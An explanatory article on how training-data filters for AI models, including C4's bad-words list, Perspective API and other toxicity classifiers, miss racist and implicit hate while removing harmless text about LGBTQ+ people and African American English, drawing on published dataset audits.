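# Why filters for AI training data miss racism, slurs and stereotypes but remove material about marginalised groups

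## How web data is filtered and how a filter can go wrong

Developers train language models and image generators on very large collections of text and pictures, most of which come from the web. They usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected since 2008, with a new snapshot published about once a month. The archive contains a lot of material that developers do not want, such as spam, broken pages, pornography and racist abuse. Nobody can read it all, so developers use filters, which are rules or models that automatically keep or remove each page or picture.

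Researchers audit these filters by comparing what goes in with what comes out, and they keep finding two faults. The filters let through racist, sexist and hateful material, and they remove harmless material about women, LGBTQ+ people, speakers of minority dialects and people outside the West. A single filter often has both faults, even though one would expect the first in a lax filter and the second in a strict one.

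### A web page on its way to a training set

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the model's data in enough detail to follow, for example, a page of sexual-health advice for gay men on a small website through the filtering process. The process starts with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots.

Software first strips out the HTML and keeps the text. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which compares several text extractors, notes that one of them drops pages where it finds too few of the small common words that mark ordinary language. A blocklist then removes pages whose web addresses are linked to spam and adult content. It checks only the address, so if someone has filed the health site under "adult", the page is removed regardless of its content. Rules about form then remove pages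 that are too short, too long, too full of symbols or too repetitive, and a language detector keeps only English. After these steps, 38.8 billion documents remain.

Removing exact copies cuts the pool to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies and repeated passages cuts it to 9.7 billion. One classifier then sorts the pages into 24 topics, including "Adult Content", and another scores their quality. The developers draw more heavily on some combinations of topic and quality than on others. The final mix holds 3.15 billion web documents, just over 1% of the starting number. Most of the missing pages were dropped because they were duplicates or junk, not because they were harmful.

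Other pipelines use a list of forbidden words. Raffel and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, and removed every page containing any word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad words". The list includes "sex", so this filter would remove the health page. C4's filters would also remove the page if it had fewer than five sentences, or if it contained a curly bracket, which the developers took as a sign of computer code. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues, adds that a page had to be classified as English with a probability of at least 0.99, a threshold that is hard to meet for a page that mixes languages.

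In the 13-stage pipeline of *FLUX* (2026), as in most such pipelines, rejection at any stage is final, so wrongful removals add up. If ten stages each wrongly removed 2% of harmless pages, independently of one another, they would together remove about 18% of harmless pages. Hateful pages go through the same stages, but most of them are not designed to detect hate.

### A captioned image on its way to a training set

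Models that connect pictures with words are trained on images paired with captions. Dataset builders collect these pairs from the web, using an image's alt-text as its caption. Alt-text is a written description that a web page can attach to an image, mainly so that screen readers can read it aloud to blind users.

Alt-text is often a poor caption. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those that had it carried something useless such as "blank". Many site owners also write alt-text to rank higher in search results. Images without alt-text are never collected by this route, so the first selection depends on the habits of the people who run websites.

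Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, found about 88 billion distinct pairs of image address and alt-text in the snapshots from 2014 to 2022. They tried to download some 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion. A toxicity classifier for the captions and a model that detects explicit images then removed about 19% of these pairs, leaving 13.6 billion. Removing images that resembled those in their test sets left 13.1 billion, from which they drew 12.8 billion at random to form CommonPool. They applied two further filters to produce their best training set, DataComp-1B, which has 1.4 billion pairs. Those two filters discarded almost nine in ten of the pairs in CommonPool.

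The curators released CommonPool as a table of web addresses, without the images, so every user must download the images again, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out. Any image that has gone offline in the meantime will also be missing from that user's copy.

The two LAION datasets, which developers have used to train image generators, were made in much the same way. Their builders also dropped captions of fewer than five characters and image files under five kilobytes.

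### Five kinds of filter

Three of the filters on these routes exist to remove harmful material. A word list filter removes any page or sentence that contains a word from a fixed list, as C4's did. A toxicity classifier is a model trained on examples labelled by people to score how hateful or abusive a text is. An NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier scores how likely an image or text is to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable. Each of these filters targets something narrower than harm in general. For example, a model trained to recognise nudity has not learned to flag a racist cartoon that contains no nudity.

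The other two kinds of filter were not designed to catch harm. CLIP filtering keeps an image and its caption only if CLIP, an OpenAI model that compares pictures with text, scores them as similar enough. A quality filter keeps text that resembles a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports for *What Are They Filtering Out?* and note that developers still expect quality filters to remove some toxic text. These two kinds matter because of how much they remove. The harm filters in DataComp removed about a fifth of the image-caption pairs, while the standard CLIP filter for the same data keeps only the 30% of pairs with the highest scores.

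### Counting the errors

As an invented example, suppose a toxicity classifier processes 1,000 sentences, of which 50 are hateful and 950 are harmless. Of the harmless sentences, 50 are about gay people.

| Sentences | Total | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Harmless, about gay people | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Harmless, about anything else | 900 | 18 | 882 |
| All | 1,000 | 68 | 932 |

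The 20 hateful sentences that the filter kept are *missed content*, or false negatives. The 38 harmless sentences that it removed are *over-removal*, or false positives. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that the filter removes, here 30 of 50, or 60%. *Precision* is the share of removed items that were harmful, here 30 of 68, or 44%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the filter removes, here 38 of 950, or 4%.

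The 4% false positive rate is an average across all harmless sentences. The rate is 40% for those about gay people and 2% for the rest. A developer who checks only the average will see a low rate and miss this difference.

Many audits report a different number, the *pass rate*, which is the share of items about some group, or from some source, that the filter keeps. If none of the hateful sentences in the example concerns gay people, the pass rate for sentences about them is 60%. Pass rates are easier to measure, because nobody has to judge whether each item is harmful, but they are harder to interpret. If half the sentences about a group were abuse and the filter removed exactly that half, the pass rate would be 50% with no over-removal, so a low pass rate is only a reason to look at what the filter removed.

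Most filters other than word lists produce a score, and the *threshold* is the score at which the filter switches from keeping an item to removing it. A stricter threshold is lower for a toxicity classifier but higher for CLIP and quality filters, where a high score is good. The choice can be quite informal. *LAION-400M* (2021) used a CLIP similarity threshold of 0.3, chosen by looking at examples, and *LAION-5B* (2022) used 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest.

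### Harm by portrayal and harm by absence

Over-removal is less obviously a harm than missed content, because it can look like just a waste of data. The usual reference for treating it as a harm is *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology. Drawing on earlier work, it distinguishes two kinds of harm. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light, demeans them, or "fails to recognize their existence altogether".

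Authors differ on whether a group's scarcity in the data is itself a representational harm. Blodgett and colleagues count language that misrepresents the distribution of groups in the population as a representational harm. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that Kate Crawford, one of the originators of the distinction between representational and allocative harms, explicitly includes under-representation in the former. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses a narrower definition that covers only negative, stereotypical or unfair portrayal. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite Blodgett and colleagues for the view that under-representation is an *allocative* harm, but that view is hard to find in Blodgett and colleagues' survey. Hong and colleagues take unequal pass rates to imply a form of representational harm.

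Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, place the harm later, when a system's output entrenches a social hierarchy. On this view, a lopsided training set could cause representational harm but would not itself be an example of it. They also observe that erasure, the failure to recognise that a group exists, is especially hard to identify because it is often an absence.

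The wider reading suits filters better because it covers both errors. Content that a filter misses can harm a group through how it portrays them, and over-removal harms a group by leaving them out of the data. But the wider reading needs limits, and *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) provides them. Under its definition, a claim of erasure has to name a better alternative to what one observes, and the social or historical pattern that the alternative would reproduce less. The paper deals mainly with system outputs but says that the selection of training data could be examined in the same way. For a filter, the natural comparison is the unfiltered pool, which is what a pass rate uses, but that pool is not always the better alternative. If most of the raw material about a group is pornography, keeping all of it would not help the group.

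### Whose absence, and how auditors can tell

Auditors use "marginalised" to mean groups with less power or standing in society than others, but they categorise people differently. Hong and colleagues look at gender, age, race, religion, sexuality, language and region. Stranisci and Hardmeier refer to groups "vulnerable to discrimination" and sort people into four categories, by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin.

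Web data has no labels for people's identities, so auditors infer identity from whatever they can detect. Hong and colleagues call this "imputed" identity, and each way of imputing it has its own weakness.

The simplest way to find text about a group is to search for words such as "lesbian" or "Muslim". This goes wrong when a word has other uses. In alt-text, "black" and "white" mostly describe clothes, so Hong and colleagues had to drop both words from their analysis. A keyword also shows only that a text mentions a group, not whether the writer belongs to the group, studies it or hates it.

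Stranisci and Hardmeier matched personal names to entries in Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia. This works only for people prominent enough to have an entry, who are mostly men and mostly Western. The study's samples contained on average 85,276 mentions of Western men and 5,292 of post-colonial women.

Hong and colleagues used commercial software to guess the age and gender of people in pictures from their faces. Its only gender labels are "male" and "female", and such tools make more mistakes with some groups than others. For geography, they used the country where a website's server appears to be, though the server may be far from the people who write the site.

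A group may have a low pass rate under a CLIP filter because the websites that show it have worse alt-text, and Hong and colleagues say they cannot rule this out from their figures. The gap in the resulting dataset exists whatever the cause, but it is uncertain whether changing the filter would close it.

### Why a stricter filter does not solve the problem

Gadre and colleagues encountered both errors when setting a threshold for their toxicity filter. They used a classifier, Detoxify, to score each caption between 0 and 1 in seven categories, and discarded a caption if any score exceeded 0.1. Some sexual captions still got through, and the classifier performed poorly on innuendo, acronyms and languages other than English. On a sample of a million captions, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the share flagged as obscene from 0.8% to 33.4% and as insults from 1.4% to 35.0%. They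 judged that this greatly increased false positives, so they kept the threshold at 0.1. Because they relied on spot checks and had no labelled data, their results indicate the direction of the effect but not the size of either error.

A filter can miss harmful text and remove harmless text at the same threshold, because the two errors concern different items. Suppose a sneering joke about immigrants, made entirely through innuendo, scores 0.05, and the sentence "I am a gay man" scores 0.40. A threshold of 0.1 keeps the joke and removes the harmless sentence. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 removes both, and raising it to 0.5 keeps both. No threshold can remove only the joke, because the filter has scored the harmless sentence higher.

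A word list has no score, but it has the same problem. Adding words catches more abuse but also removes more harmless pages, and it will not catch abuse written in ordinary vocabulary. CLIP and quality filters are worse in one respect, because their scores do not measure harm. With a stricter threshold, a CLIP filter removes more images that match their captions poorly, and a quality filter removes more text that is unlike its reference text, whether or not the material is hateful.

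## Word lists

The C4 filter uses Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, compiled the list to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. The company admits in its notes to the list that the choice of words is subjective. For each word, it asked, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It invited anyone to add words and released the list under an open licence in 28 languages, including Klingon.

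A photo library loses little by leaving a word out of its suggestions, because customers can still type it. Deleting every web page that contains the word is much more drastic, and Shutterstock did not choose the words for that purpose.

The English list has about 400 entries. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes them as overwhelmingly sexual, with a handful of racial slurs and a few terms connected with white supremacy, such as "swastika" and "white power". The list is therefore aimed mainly at pornography and only slightly at racism.

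### One word removes the page

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* describes some cleaning rules that remove single lines and others that remove whole pages. The developers dropped lines that did not end in a full stop or similar punctuation and lines of fewer than three words. They also dropped any line containing the word "Javascript", because many pages carry a warning to switch it on. But if a page contained a word from the bad-words list, they dropped the whole page, whatever else was on it.

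This rule is more likely to remove long pages. If one sentence in a thousand contains a listed word, a page of ten sentences has about a 1% chance of removal, while a court judgment of 500 sentences has a 39% chance.

The word-list filter cut C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion. It removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the removed pages were longer. They averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed.

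The list also affected T5, the language model that Google trained on C4. T5's developers built its vocabulary from text already filtered with the list, so the model has no single unit for the word "sex" and represents it as "s" and "ex".

### An audit of the removed pages

Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that suppressing words such as "twink" would weaken the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people, but they had not measured this. They credited the observation to William Agnew, who also co-wrote *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, an audit that measured what the list removed.

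Dodge, Agnew and their colleagues first examined the topics of the removed pages, using software to sort a random 100,000 of them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters were largely sexual, and these held 31% of the pages. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Some of the remaining clusters consisted of hate speech, and the researchers characterised whole clusters, not single pages, so the other 69% of removals can't all be counted as mistakes. Still, a list made up mostly of sexual terms removed a lot of text about other things.

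They then checked 22 search patterns for words about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, to see which were most associated with removal. They used pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. For example, if the list removes 8% of all pages but 16% of the pages containing a given word, the ratio is 2, and the measure (in base 2) is 1. "Lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual" had the highest values. Racial and ethnic terms scored lower. The high value for "heterosexual" suggests that part of the explanation is that pages discussing anyone's sexual orientation are likely to use the word "sex".

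Many pornographic pages use the word "lesbian" too, so the researchers read a random sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. With so few pages, the true shares could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. On these figures, most of the removed pages with either word were the kind the developers wanted to remove, but a substantial minority were not.

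The largest differences in the audit were between dialects of English. To estimate dialect from vocabulary, the researchers used an existing statistical model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census data on race and ethnicity. They assigned each page to its most probable dialect.

| Dialect assigned to the page | Removed by the list | Share of the final C4 |
|---|---|---|
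| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Part of the gap may come from how dialect was measured. If a model judges dialect by vocabulary, a listed word that is common in tweets by Black Americans can both put a page in the first row and get it removed. The model was also built for tweets, which are very different from most web pages.

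The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and left the dialect with 0.07% of C4, so it had made up only about 0.11% of the pages before the list was applied. Dropping the list would not have made the dialect common in C4. Most of the shortage arose earlier, from what people publish on the web, what Common Crawl collects and what the other cleaning rules keep.

The Shutterstock list also flags newer web text unevenly by gender. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) applied four filters, including this list, to sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. The list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

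Those rates are so high because the study calculated them only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They show which groups the list catches more often, but not how often it removes a typical sentence. Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures are a better guide to that, because they cover all sentences naming a person the researchers could identify. The list removed 4.2% of those about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men.

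### Harmless sentences that match, and harmful ones that do not

A few invented sentences are enough to produce both errors by hand.

| Sentence | Listed word | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The clinic gives gay men free advice on safer sex." | sex | Page removed |
| "Someone painted a swastika on the synagogue last night." | swastika | Page removed |
| "Girls have no head for maths, so give the place to a boy." | none | Page kept |

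The first sentence is health advice. The filter checks only vocabulary, and sex education shares much of its vocabulary with pornography. A developer could take "sex" off the list, but then some pornography that uses no other listed word would get through.

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who shouts a slur at a neighbour uses it, while a newspaper that quotes the slur in a report on the trial only mentions it. A filter based on a word list treats both cases the same, so it removes news stories, victims' accounts and academic studies of abuse along with the abuse itself.

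Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because the speaker is actually using the word. Members of a group sometimes use a slur against them in a friendly or defiant way. Dodge and colleagues cite research showing that people find one such word, a variant of the best-known slur against Black people, less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. The word is on the list, and the filter has no information about who is speaking, so it treats friendly banter between Black writers the same as racist abuse. Bender, Gebru and colleagues add that developers who filter out what marginalised people write also lose text that describes those people positively.

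The third sentence in the table is a sexist stereotype made entirely of words that no one would put on a list. Much racism is worded this way too. *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language* (2023) covers posts that promote white supremacy without directly attacking anyone, for instance by glorifying Nazism. One example, from the forum Stormfront, includes the phrase "help the white race". Even direct attacks may contain no slur, such as a post in the dataset from the message board 4chan that calls Africans inferior animals.

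Writers can also avoid a filter by respelling a word, for example by replacing a letter with a digit. A filter that looks for exact matches will miss the new spelling unless someone has listed it too. Writers can put the word in another language, since the developers of C4 checked its English pages against the English list. They can also use a code, such as "88", which white supremacists write for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter. Adding "88" to the list would catch this code, but it would also remove every page containing that number.

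### How much hateful text the list misses

The best measure of how much harmful content a word list misses would be its recall, the share of harmful pages that it removes. To calculate recall, researchers would need people to label a large random sample of web pages, including pages that contain no listed word. The available studies use less direct evidence.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched the finished C4 for toxic language with a different word list and with a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter. The word list marked 0.01% of documents as toxic, and the classifier marked 5.75%. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the study counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged even one sentence, so a long document with a single false alarm would count. But the comparison does show the danger of checking a word list filter with another word list.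 The result will look clean because the filter has already removed most of what the second list can find.

The study's lexicon separates offensive terms that refer to minorities from those that do not. The word search found 158,000 uses of the first kind in C4 and only 47 of the second, as one would expect from a filter list with hundreds of sexual terms and few slurs. The 158,000 uses make up only about one in every million words of the dataset, and some may be quotations or have an innocent sense.

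*BeanCounter* (2024) introduces a dataset of business filings and compares it with C4. It selects sentences that mention demographic groups from both datasets, matching how often each group appears. The filings' average toxicity scores were 59% to 89% lower than C4's. This shows that the text about these groups that remained in C4 after word-list filtering is, on average, considerably more hostile than it needs to be. Business filings are unusually polite, however, so the gap does not mean that C4 is full of abuse.

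Some of the remaining bias is spread across many pages, none of which looks harmful on its own. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either "Jewish" or "Arab". Near "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. News about wars could explain some of the gap even if the writers weren't prejudiced. Whatever the cause, the gap comes from ordinary words that a word list doesn't filter out.

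The most recent figures on what gets through come from a 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues. They ran 257,210 sentences that had passed all four filters through three "guardrails", models that developers use to block harmful requests and answers in a working AI system. One of these, MD-Judge, classed 2,948 of the sentences, a little over 1%, as toxic or as harmful in how they represented people.

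This is a count of one model's classifications, and people often disagreed with the guardrails. On a separate set of 500 sentences, chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, all three guardrails classified as unsafe a sentence accusing the Democratic party of using asylum as a "guise" to bring in "massive numbers of foreigners", which no filter flagged. An annotator wanted to keep it because removing it would mean losing a political viewpoint. People disagree about what counts as implicit hate, so there may be no agreed answer to how much of it a word list misses.

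The same audit shows gaps even in the list's coverage of sex, the subject it covers best. Advertisers can sell sex in polite language, and an advertisement for "camgirls", who perform sexually on webcam, passed all four filters, as did one for "call girls in Hyderabad".

### Why developers still use lists

A word list needs no labelled examples or trained model, and a computer can check a page against 400 words almost instantly, which matters when there are a billion pages to check. A list is also easy to inspect. If the owner of a health website asks why a page is missing from C4, anyone with the list can point to the word responsible, whereas a classifier may provide only a score.

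Word-list filtering is also easy to reproduce, because the same list always removes the same pages from a given collection. Dodge and colleagues relied on this when they published C4 with and without the list filter, so that others could study exactly what it had removed. They still recommended that developers stop using such lists to build datasets from web pages.

Many developers seem to have moved away from word lists, at least as the main filter for harm. Of the datasets examined in *What's In My Big Data?*, only C4 used keywords to filter out toxic text. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which introduced a version of the OSCAR dataset, uses a list of about 3.7 million web addresses to identify adult content. Schools use the same list to control internet access. This method avoids removing a medical page because of a single word, but a list of adult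 sites will not catch racist sites.

For many well-known models, readers cannot tell from the published reports whether the developers used a word list. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no description of harm filtering in the reports for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and several others. The report for Google's Gemma mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers", which may or may not include a word list.

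Word lists are also used to search training data, where a false match does less damage than in filtering. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a search engine for the training data of Apertus, a Swiss language model. The researchers searched that data for the words on Shutterstock's list and for a larger collection of slurs and insults covering more than 137 languages. When a search like this turns up a sex-education page, a person can read it and leave it in the dataset.

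## Toxicity classifiers for text

Toxicity classifiers learn from whole comments that people have labelled. Because these comments are unbalanced, the classifiers learn to associate abuse with particular words and dialects. With more balanced comments, they could in principle learn to tell a quoted slur from one used as abuse, and so avoid the worst mistakes of a word list.

The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to score online comments. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the API and found that 29 used it to filter training data for language models. The service will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its influence will last longer, because Jigsaw also released labelled comments for public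 competitions. Detoxify, the classifier that filtered the captions in DataComp, was trained on comments from three of those competitions.

### From labelled comments to a removed page

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a Jigsaw classifier. It was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. People labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make you leave a discussion". A neural network then adjusted its weights to bring its predictions close to these labels. It gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1, and whoever uses the classifier chooses the score above which a comment counts as toxic.

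Toxicity in this sense differs from racism. A crude insult to a referee counts as toxic, while a courteous essay arguing that one race is less intelligent than another may not. Hartmann and colleagues add that the annotators' instructions were looser than the published definition. Annotators could label a comment toxic for rudeness alone, even if it seemed unlikely to drive anyone away.

Perspective's scores are easy to misread because Jigsaw normalised them against a set of comments of which half were toxic. Suppose that 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in such a set are toxic, which makes the odds 7 to 3. If only 5% of the comments in another collection are toxic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds that a comment scoring 0.7 is toxic fall to 7 to 57, or a chance of about 11%. A developer who removed everything scoring around 0.7 from that collection would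 mostly be removing harmless text.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of any text, an undocumented limit. A developer who submitted whole web pages would have filtered them by their opening lines. Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The same filter at the same threshold could therefore remove different pages at different times.

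### How "gay" becomes a sign of abuse

Early versions of the Jigsaw classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues traced this to the Wikipedia comments used for training, where "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 57.4% of the 868 comments containing the word in the same dataset were labelled toxic. In a general sample of the Wikipedia comments, 9.6% were toxic.

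A toy classifier shows what a model can learn from those numbers. It adds a starting value and a weight for each word in the text to get a total, *z*. The score is 1/(1 + e^−z), which is always between 0 and 1.

A comment with no informative words should score 0.096, the overall rate of toxicity, which requires a starting value of ln(0.096/0.904), or −2.24. If "gay" is the only informative word, the score that best fits the labels is 0.574, which requires a total of ln(0.574/0.426), or 0.30. The weight for "gay" is the difference between the two values, 2.54. Suppose that "idiot", which is nearly always an insult, has a weight of 4.

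| Invented sentence | Total | Score | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot." | −2.24 + 4.00 = 1.76 | 0.85 | Removed |
| "I am a gay man." | −2.24 + 2.54 = 0.30 | 0.57 | Removed |
| "I am a tall man." | −2.24 | 0.10 | Kept |
| "Those people have never understood hard work." | −2.24 | 0.10 | Kept |

The toy model correctly learned that most comments containing "gay" in its training data were abusive, and then applied that pattern to a man describing himself. It gives the sneer about "those people" the same score as a remark about height because none of the words in the sneer has a weight.

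Unlike the toy model, a neural network can take account of the words around "gay". But it is unlikely to learn to tell toxic uses from harmless ones if its training data contains few harmless examples. Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to contain the most affected identity words. The differences in false positive rate between identity terms, added up over 51 terms, fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages did not reduce them, so the imbalance between toxic and harmless uses seems to be a cause.

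The usual measure of a classifier's quality, the AUC, can hide this problem. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In a simulation by Dixon and colleagues, comments contained "tall", "average" or "short", and the AUC was 0.93 within each group. It fell to 0.79 when they pooled the comments, because all those containing "short" scored too high. The classifier could separate toxic from harmless comments well within the "short" group, but a single threshold for all comments would remove too many from that group. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, warn that the choice of threshold can also drastically change how biased a classifier appears.

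The problem was still present when *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reran a test of hate detectors on text written by language models. Perspective correctly flagged 87 samples about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508 others about them. All but one of the detectors did badly on this group. The original study had not found such a gap, so the size of the problem may depend a lot on the sample.

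### Who labels African American English as offensive

A classifier can also be biased against text that mentions no group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined the labels in several widely used sets of tweets. In a set of about 25,000, annotators tended to label tweets in African American English as offensive but not as hate speech. The estimated probability that a tweet was in the dialect had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" and a slightly negative correlation with "hate speech".

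Some of the tweets in African American English that annotators labelled offensive may really have been offensive, and the correlation between dialect and label cannot show how many. But when researchers drew annotators' attention to a tweet's dialect, the annotators became significantly less likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Some of the original labels therefore reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect. Models trained on those labels learned the same pattern and flagged tweets in the dialect as offensive up to twice as often as others.

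Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets. They then ran the classifiers on tweets from users whose language a statistical model strongly associated with either Black or white Americans. The C4 audit later used the same model.

| Training tweets | Annotators | Predicted label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
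|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 | Crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 24,783 | Crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 91,951 | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| 91,951 | Crowdworkers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| 20,360 | Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 16,849 | Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 16,849 | Researchers | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 6,909 | Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

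Choosing expert annotators did not remove the gap. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the smallest dataset, and the classifier trained on it still flagged Black-aligned tweets for sexism almost twice as often.

Nobody had labelled the tweets in this test, so the percentages are not false positive rates. Individual words explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. A casual variant of the best-known slur against Black people appeared in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the others. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained this word, most gaps narrowed, and one classifier predicted hate speech less often for Black-aligned tweets (58%) than for white-aligned ones (65%). Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, however, the classifier trained on the largest dataset predicted hate speech for 7.4% of Black-aligned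 tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones.

### Reclaimed slurs

The correct label for a reclaimed slur depends on who is writing. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took 109 tweets that used slurs without apparent hostility, all by people who gave non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They turned the tweets into templates and filled each with slurs against LGBTQ+ people. Six transgender or non-binary annotators, two per post, judged the resulting posts. They found 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and 82.4% harmful if the author was an outsider.

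Perspective and Detoxify receive only the text of these posts, not who wrote them. They caught less than half of the posts that annotators considered harmful if written by someone outside the group, and most of the posts they flagged were ones that annotators considered harmless if written by a member of the group. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Detoxify, because the researchers had chosen tweets that it scored as highly toxic.

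Without extra help, the language models in the study did little better. On posts by authors from within the group, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 0.18, while flagging every post would have given about 0.16. Telling the models about the author and showing them four worked examples raised GPT-3.5's precision to 0.31 and LLaMA 2's from 0.19 to 0.40. These models are old, but filters still face this difficulty because a scraped web page often does not show whether its author belongs to the group.

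Sometimes the wording reveals that the writer belongs to the group being discussed, as in "some of us". On posts of this kind, no system had a precision above 0.08 without extra help. Hardly any of those posts were harmful, which makes high precision difficult but also means there was little reason to filter them out.

### What the classifiers do not recognise

A classifier learns the kinds of abuse that its training data contains. In the table of tweets above, the classifier trained on 16,849 tweets labelled almost no tweets as racist, whoever wrote them. Davidson and colleagues suspect this is because most of the racist examples in its training data were about Muslims. The best-known slur against Black people appeared in only four tweets across that dataset and the activists' dataset combined. A model could do well on held-out tweets from such a collection and still fail to recognise most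 anti-Black racism.

Polite or implied racism is harder for classifiers to learn, because readers recognise it by knowing a stereotype or a piece of history that the sentence doesn't state. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate.

Toxicity classifiers are also inconsistent across languages. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, but German text tended to score as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

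### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test that exposes both errors. They interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate and wrote 3,728 short cases in 29 categories, many of them by filling templates with the names of seven groups. Most harmless cases closely resemble hateful ones, so a system can't pass by reacting to individual words.

They tested Perspective, another commercial system called SiftNinja, and two classifiers based on BERT, an earlier Google language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in some of the categories and includes only one of the BERT classifiers.

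| Type of case | Correct label | Perspective | BERT | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]." | Hateful | 98.6 | 88.6 | 7.9 |
| "[Group] belong in a zoo." | Hateful | 85.0 | 71.4 | 0.0 |
| A slur used as an insult | Hateful | 66.0 | 60.4 | 50.0 |
| Hate with digits for letters | Hateful | 68.2 | 48.0 | 16.2 |
| "I live with two [group]." | Harmless | 84.1 | 20.6 | 100.0 |
| "[Group] are great." | Harmless | 54.0 | 21.7 | 100.0 |
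| "No [group] deserves to die." | Harmless | 3.8 | 12.8 | 96.2 |
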